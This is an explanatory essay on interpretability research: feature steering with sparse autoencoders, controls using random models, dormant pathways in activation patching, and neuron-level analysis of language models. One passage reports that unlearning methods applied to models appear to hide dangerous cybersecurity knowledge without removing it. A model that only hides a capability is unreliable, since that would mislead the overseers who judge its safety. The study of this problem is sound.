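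One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because its top texts contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". They steered it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 replies at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

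If the label is right, turning the feature up should keep or increase the disclaimers. But at +500 the model often wrote like a philosopher, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Much of this was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 replies had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Turning it down moderately raised the share of replies written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, and the vocabulary stayed as varied as before. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, so most replies had both the disclaimer and the new voice.

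Two other Qwen features served as comparisons. With one, philosophical vocabulary became steadily more common as steering strength rose, apart from a small drop at the highest strength. With the other, it rose slightly and then fell sharply, but 89% of the replies at the highest strength were broken. A fall at high strength is therefore evidence of a second behaviour only if the text is still coherent.

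The original label may have been part of the problem. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had Claude Opus 4.7 label the Qwen feature again from unsteered texts, the new label described introspective self-reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. Someone starting from that label would have been much less surprised by the philosopher. The experiment still showed that the original label was bad, but it is weaker evidence that one direction has two unrelated meanings.

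It is also unclear how common such switches are. An automatic screen of 50 Qwen features, with 12,000 replies, flagged one candidate, which was repetitive junk. But the screen looked for a drop in the words typical of a feature. It would have missed the disclaimer feature's switch, which prompted the screen, because those words became more common there.

### Three features removed together

The second experiment combined the disclaimer feature with features labelled as philosophy of mind and as wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted all three, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with invented codes. One listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

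Since the combined push was nearly twice as long, they compared it with other pushes of about the same size:

| What was subtracted | Replies with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

Reading the replies makes the contrast with random directions even clearer. All seven replies in the top row contained real placeholder codes or quantities, while most of the six from random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the top row and 2 of 400 for random directions.

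The detector searches for patterns as specific as "Vc." followed by a number, clearly taken from the combined condition's own output. By the usual criteria for broken text, the three features did less damage than the random directions (4.2% against 8.5%). So the control shows that the three features cause an unusual kind of damage, but it doesn't show that they cause more damage. The difference between the three features and the single feature at double strength is also within the margin of error.

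Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for writing with real content. This goes further than their evidence. They subtracted a fixed vector at every token instead of setting each feature to zero. The philosophy feature was on average about 12 units more active on introspective replies than on recipes and similar text, but the push along its direction was 500. Unless its decoder direction is unusually long, this drove the model far past the point where the feature was off. Pushing that hard against three directions can break a recipe even if the model doesn't need those features to write one.

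The results only partly carried over to the other models. In Gemma, turning up three features broke 58% of replies to the practical prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, subtracting three features broke 21%, subtracting one feature with an equally large push broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. So in Llama, subtracting three features may break more replies than subtracting one mostly because the combined push is larger.

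### Fluency checks that miss the damage

The usual criteria for broken text are crude. The detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first used flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters or repeats a word six times or a character 21 times in a row. When they turned the three Qwen features up together, it flagged none of the replies to the practical prompts. But the ratio of different words to total words in these replies was only 35% of normal. The model was repeating whole phrases, which none of the three rules catches.

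Measuring perplexity with the unsteered model didn't solve this problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set a limit of twice the usual average improbability per token, measured on a logarithmic scale. Text in the philosopher's voice scored 6.8 times the usual value and failed. Text from a feature that made the model repeat the same few words, separated by commas, scored 1.3 times the usual value and passed. Because repetition is easier to predict than a change of style, this kind of filter can discard the replies that would confirm an unusual label.

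### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Randomised models became a standard control through work on images. A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which pixels of an image led a network to its answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as the learned parameters are replaced.

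Plain gradient maps changed when the network was randomised, but maps made by guided backpropagation stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the answer back to the pixels. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

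Maps that multiply the input by the gradient are especially relevant here because attribution maps use the same formula, with feature activations in place of pixels. In a partly random network, these input maps still showed the outline of a bird, because the outline came from the input. Only the signs of the scores depended on the network, and they lost any relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. An attribution map may look sensible because the active features suit the text, even if the gradient part is meaningless. To check this, one could keep the activations, compute the gradient with randomised upper layers and see whether the same features still score highest.

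*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later disputed part of this, finding that the outcome depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. So a method can fail the check because the test images have only one thing to highlight.

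*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls throughout the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent activity related to the people's emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The AI version tests a language model with random parameters on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal directions correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly read the sentiment from the model's activity. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss, since even a random network passes on information about its input. The paper therefore also suggests partial controls, such as randomising one block of layers, to find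 where a result comes from.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training them on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A judge model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained model, though the difference was clearer in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control that kept the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

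Even a random network processes the same word the same way each time, which is enough for an SAE to find a feature for that word and for the judge to label it. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that fires on one word is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fired in several languages, would be much harder to find in a random network.

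Randomising the model works as a control for labels and maps but not for steering. A randomised model writes gibberish, so turning up a coffee feature can't make it write about coffee. For steering, researchers can keep the trained model and randomise the dictionary of features instead.

### Random and retrained dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder's detector vectors instead. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

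In one test, causal editing, they replaced some of the feature activations for a statement about Paris with those for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the milder version 0.73. Scores were 0.57 to 0.62 with fully random decoder directions and 0.63 with random detectors.

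The near tie is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 that it learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.6 with a real concept is therefore far above chance, and the milder version is hardly random. The fully random versions are a fairer control, and they scored only slightly lower.

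The test also involves choosing which of 73,728 features to swap, and a large enough set of random directions can approximate almost any edit. It is therefore better evidence about the dictionary as a whole than about whether one labelled feature has the effect expected from its label. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

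Another control is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start. If a feature is one of the model's own units, it should reappear. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model from three random starts. The dictionaries shared fewer than 2% of their features when both the encoder and decoder vectors had to match, and fewer than 10% had a close match when only the decoder directions were compared.

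When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large encoder and decoder values, the strictly shared fraction rose to about 35% of the surviving features. But most features didn't survive. In the SAEs they used for steering, the penalty cut the number of working features from 16,384 to 1,699. A smaller dictionary without the penalty might be as stable, but they didn't test one.

Steering also improved. A judge model rated 13.0% of steered replies as closer to the labelled concept, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE received a usable label, and the 13.0% excludes the rest. If every feature without a label had failed, the rate would have been 8.0%. Either way, most features in this very small model didn't steer as labelled.

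A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be useful. If it steers reliably, its direction does affect the model. But its absence from other dictionaries undermines the claim that it is a unit the model itself uses, rather than one of many ways to divide up the same activity. Before making that claim, a researcher should find the nearest feature in a second dictionary and repeat the steering test with it.

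### Tests where the features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which researchers don't know for a real model.

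When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not hold for real models. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well with mostly wrong features.

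Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a real model, GPT-2 Small, on a task that researchers already understood in detail. The model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary" by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. Three facts about each sentence matter for this process: which name is the answer, which is repeated, and which comes first.

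They computed a direction for each possible value of these facts by averaging. For sentences whose answer is Mary,

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activity of the relevant part of the model. These directions served as a benchmark for the SAEs, because someone who knows the task can compute them without training a dictionary.

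One test replaced the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{a}$ and checked whether the model could still do the task. Another removed the reconstruction and left only the average activity and the remainder:

$$a \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$$

If the model can still find the right name after this, the information was in the part that the dictionary missed, and a heat map of the dictionary's features would leave it out. Other edits changed single facts, for example by exchanging the features for one name with those for another, to check whether features had the effects that their descriptions suggested.

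Edits made with some of the newer SAE designs worked about as well as edits made with the benchmark directions. This is among the better evidence that SAE features can correspond to quantities a model uses. But these SAEs were trained only on sentences of this kind, while most people steer with SAEs trained on general text. The method also requires knowing how the model solves the task, which is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

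### What turning a feature up or down can prove

Even with every control in place, the two kinds of intervention support different claims. If the model names coffee when the coffee feature is turned up, but not after comparable pushes in other directions, then later layers can turn the feature's direction into the word. The unsteered model may still name coffee by another route, such as copying the word from the prompt.

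Ablation tests the heat map more directly, because it removes a feature that was present in the reply under study. A change in the reply shows that the model needed the feature for that prompt only, provided the ablation didn't cause general damage. The feature may still have mattered if nothing changes, because redundancy and self-repair can hide its role.

Redundancy can also make positive results misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to overdetermination, the philosophical term for cases where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Intervening on any one of them can then seem to confirm a complete explanation. Exhaustive studies of toy networks found many incompatible explanations that fitted the same behaviour. One successful steering test can't rule these out, but more targeted interventions can eliminate some of them.

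### Dormant pathways

Steering can also put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. This danger seems obvious when someone clamps a feature to ten times its maximum. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it can happen even in activation patching, where a researcher runs the model on one text and replaces part of its internal state with the value from another real text.

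Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input to the output through the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch the state from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two axes. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for input 5 without changing the third value. It does this by using the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, which never happens in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

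They found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small, in the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of its preference for the right name each patch removed, where anything above 100% means that the wrong name wins on average:

| What was patched | Feed-forward part, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
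|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole feed-forward activity slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when they took out the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and other experiments supported its role, so they regard it as faithful.

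In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The full patch changes the output from 1 to 5, but without the ineffective part the output reaches only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the correct answer too. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, while their own studies had reached around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small number of changed answers can still matter, since three components that each removed half the preference would together reverse it.

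The reply is right that the removal test can't settle the matter alone. But the reply doesn't show that the model uses the suspicious direction, and the toy network never produces the state (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues note that the toy example depends on the choice of axes, and that rotating them can make the suspicious direction take the place of the faithful one. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the network, which makes that reading less natural.

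Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check. They prove that if someone splits a state into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching everything. In the toy network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

| What was patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Everything | +4 |
| The third value | +4 |
| The direction halfway between the first two axes | +4 |
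| The direction "first value minus second value" | −4 |

The suspicious direction has an effect only because another direction that normally cancels it is left unchanged. In general, changing part of the state can have a larger effect than changing all of it only if changing the rest moves the output the opposite way. So a trained direction with a larger effect than the whole state isn't necessarily a purer version of the concept.

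Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to how researchers train directions. When training kept rewarding a larger effect, patching one direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. When training aimed to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. By their standard, even the faithful direction in GPT-2 has an inflated effect, because its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

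SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so it doesn't directly cause this kind of inflation. But researchers can reintroduce it by choosing the features with the highest output scores, or the steering strength that gives the best result. As a check, they can replace the whole state with one from a text that contains the concept, and compare the effect with that of steering the single feature. They can also measure how far the model's activity ranges along the feature's decoder direction on ordinary texts, and test whether the steering effect still appears within that range.

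### Which result supports which claim

The table assumes that the text stays coherent and that the researcher tests on new prompts.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on texts that fit its label | The label describes when the feature is active | Whether the model uses it, or whether a random network would have a similar feature |
| Turning it up produces the labelled concept | A push along this direction can cause the effect | Whether other pushes would do the same |
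| Matched random directions and unrelated features don't produce it | The effect is specific to this direction or close relatives of it | Whether the unsteered model produces the concept this way |
| The effect appears at strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text | The result doesn't depend on an extreme push | Whether the combination of active features is natural, and whether the pathway is normally dormant |
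| Setting an active feature to zero removes the predicted part of the reply | The model needed the feature for that reply | Other prompts, and the other features involved |
| Setting it to zero changes nothing | The feature wasn't needed on its own | Whether it contributed alongside a backup |
| A matching feature in a second dictionary behaves the same way | The result isn't an accident of one training run | Whether both dictionaries divide up the model's activity in the same wrong way |

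## Using neurons or built-in concepts instead of learned features

So far, most rows on a heat map have stood for features from a dictionary that researchers train after the model is finished. Such dictionaries leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and two trained from different random starts may share few features. Researchers can instead use the model's own neurons, or train the model from the start to compute with labelled concepts. They still need to check that the map predicts the effect of removing a neuron or concept, and that steering with it does what its label suggests.

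### What a neuron adds

Each feed-forward part of a modern language model receives a vector $x$ for every token. A neuron in it typically takes two readings of this vector and multiplies them:

$$a_n(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the left-hand reading works as a gate. If the gate reading is 3 and the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate reading is −3, the activation is only about 0.3. The feed-forward part then adds the contributions of all its neurons to the residual stream:

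$$\sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n$$

The output vector $w_n$ is a model parameter, so it doesn't depend on the text. The neuron can therefore only add a multiple of $w_n$, which points in the opposite direction when the activation is negative.

This sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction but no remainder, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the feed-forward part's output. Researchers can draw an activation map from the $a_n$, or an attribution map by using $w_n$ in place of the decoder direction. The attribution is still an estimate, since a neuron's contribution passes through later layers before it affects the answer. The attention parts have no neurons of this kind, so a neuron map leaves them out.

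The map is also very large. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, and nearly all of them have a nonzero activation at every token because SiLU hardly ever outputs exactly zero.

### The older case against neurons

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When a rater in that paper scored neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, the median score was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. Also in 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

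Superposition seemed to explain all this. If a network has more concepts than neurons, it might put unrelated concepts on the same neuron because they rarely occur together. The combinations would then be arbitrary, and studying a neuron more closely would not make sense of it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, lists two further objections. A concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, so a neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 20 might not be comparable. Facts also seem to be spread over many neurons, which would make a single fact hard to find or remove.

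### Anthropic's study of what neurons write

Most of the older evidence was about which texts make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output, and tested their account by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" when the model recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the same name in both cases, though someone who saw only those two prompts might conclude that it mixes computer security with the Bible. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

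The example also shows how easily a steering test could go wrong. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds $-w_n$. A researcher who tried to strengthen its effect by adding $+w_n$ would push the model away from "John" and might reject a correct label.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, a much lower rate than the older work would suggest. This is a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative could go uncounted, because it never adds both at once. The finding also doesn't mean that a short description can cover all the texts in which a neuron fires.

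The output vector is exact, but someone still has to work out which concept it stands for. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here describe how small changes at one layer affect the rest of the model. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to translate a vector into tokens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. An improved version groups similar activations and in effect discards the groups that give poor readings. Both versions describe the vector's average effect, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt.

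The evidence for the other two objections was mixed. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that one label can work for neurons in different places. Facts did turn out to be distributed across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, so researchers who ablate neurons one at a time will often see no effect, as with SAE features. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

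### Goodfire's account of messy neurons

A month earlier, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata had gone further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the OpenAI project that found so few readable neurons. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both kinds of picture contain.

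Another piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that later neurons could decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

The essay attributes much of InceptionV1's disorder to its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable, but 99–100% of them became easy to interpret after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixtures recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to offshoots of something it already detects. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" began responding to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which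 doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

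This flexibility is a problem when the figure is used as evidence, because with loose enough wording, a person can find something in common between almost any two inputs. The V shape is a better explanation than most because it predicts that other V shapes will activate the neuron too.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's view more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward parts consist of many small networks, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these networks to zero at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

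They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Starting from the description, a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers used the simulated values in place of the real ones. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.

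The use of random text makes the 95% easy to overrate, as it does for SAE labels. The simulation is more informative because a description scores well only if it captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model depends on. But the simulation covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues say neurons have most of their influence. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated functions, and conclude only that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions.

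### Pushing on single neurons

A researcher steers with a neuron by adding a multiple of $w_n$ to the residual stream. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a given concept. The choice relied on the passages that most activated a neuron, the neuron's automated description and the J-lens reading of its output.

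Neurons chosen this way steered the model about as well as trained methods did, although finding them required no training. They recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results fit what Arad and colleagues found for SAE features, which steer much better when researchers select them by their effect on the output.

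Neurons have a practical advantage when a model changes. A transcoder can go out of date for an edited fact, as Friedman and Song found, but a finetuned model still has the same neurons as its original, so researchers can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

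The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, gives an idea of what happens without any selection. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. The size of the push was

$$c = \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{r}{\|w_n\|}$$

where $r$ is the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer. The push was therefore $\alpha$ times as long as the vector itself. They started at $\alpha = 1.25$ and tried weaker pushes, down to 0.5, if the reply was incoherent.

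The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%). For example, it introduced itself as a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

These pushes are large, and the replies are somewhat unstable. About a third of replies under strong pushes changed when only the grouping of prompts into batches changed, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun. Nobody had predicted a smallpox persona, so it suggests a label rather than confirming one. One could then test that label with other questions, at lower strengths, and against random directions of the same size.

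### What remains disputed about neurons

How sparse neurons are depends on how one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models. For each one, the study measured how many of the strongest neurons it had to keep at every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number to keep went up:

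| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, compared with fewer than 300 active features in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. This comparison somewhat overstates the neurons' disadvantage, because those SAEs may miss as much as 35% of the variance, while the kept neurons preserve nearly all of the model's predictions. A map for one answer also needs only the neurons that affect that answer, which Arora and colleagues identify using gradients.

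Goodfire's figure of 7.8% counts only active neurons in the experts that the router chooses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

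Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models use superposition to compress features in the residual stream, where they most need to, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, neurons can be readable even though steering with them is imprecise. Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neuron output vectors share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and pushing along one also pushes partly along many others.

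Several researchers are less optimistic than Cammarata. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall understanding of models. Cammarata agrees that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This seems to me the main open issue for heat maps, because a readable label for each of 4,600 rows doesn't explain what the rows do together.

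### Concepts built in during training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI systems, trained Steerling-8B to route its predictions through concepts that people could label in advance. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps.

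Because no suitable list of concepts existed, they built one. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text, one passage at a time. Each concept has a short name, a one-sentence description and a set of typical words.

The concept module sits between the last layer and the step that computes the logits. It writes the model's final vector $h$ as a sum of concepts plus a residual:

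$$h = \sum_c a_c\, e_c + r$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of concept $c$ and $e_c$ is its embedding, the vector that stands for it. The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with a fixed vector $W_y$, so it splits up in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c a_c\,(e_c \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

This is the attribution formula with a fixed vector in place of the gradient. The scores are exact because no nonlinear layers come afterwards. If a concept for tenancy law has an activation of 2, and its embedding has a dot product of 0.9 with the vector for "landlord" and 0.1 with the vector for "computer", the concept contributes 1.8 to the "landlord" logit and 0.2 to the "computer" logit. Setting its activation to zero lowers the difference between the logits by exactly 1.6. For feature B in the invented example, attribution predicted a fall of 1.2, but ablation produced a fall of 0.7.

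Some of the model's activity has no label. The residual $r$ gets its own score, and the design that Steerling-8B builds on adds unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss. Training discourages the unlabelled concepts from overlapping with the labelled ones.

### A formal definition of faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness for a particular model, set of interventions and tolerance $\xi$. They require an attribution method to meet two conditions.

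**Agreement** means that the scores predict the effects of the interventions. If $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the change in a logit that the scores imply and $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that actually occurs, then

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

**Validity** means the model's training covered the states the interventions create. If an intervention removes a word, the model must have been trained on texts with masked words. If it edits a concept, the new value must lie within the range of activations observed for that concept, or among values sampled during training.

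The definition is useful for ordinary models too. Feature B's attribution agrees with the ablation only if the tolerance is at least 0.5. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum fails the validity condition, no matter how well the result matches the label. The validity condition also addresses the concern about dormant pathways.

Madsen and colleagues add three more conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for at least a stated share of the prediction. They call the conditions about the computation causal faithfulness and those about descriptions and coverage semantic faithfulness.

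They argue that SAEs fall short because training an SAE on a finished model doesn't guarantee that its features play a causal role. That is fair, but they overstate the evidence when they say that random SAEs match trained ones at causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues found this only for the milder version of their random SAEs.

### Steering Steerling-8B by concept

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Guide Labs injects and suppresses concepts. To inject a concept, the software adds the concept's embedding only at positions that are still masked. This resembles what the model saw in training, and the injection fades out as the text fills in. To suppress a concept, the software removes its contribution in the concept module.

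Guide Labs tested injection with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A judge model rated the 2,000 replies:

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| With steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steering often introduced the concept, which was otherwise almost absent, but lowered quality by 16%. This is good evidence that many of the built-in concepts have roughly the effects you would expect from their labels. But the only baseline was no steering, so the result doesn't show whether a prompt, an SAE feature or a random direction would have done as well.

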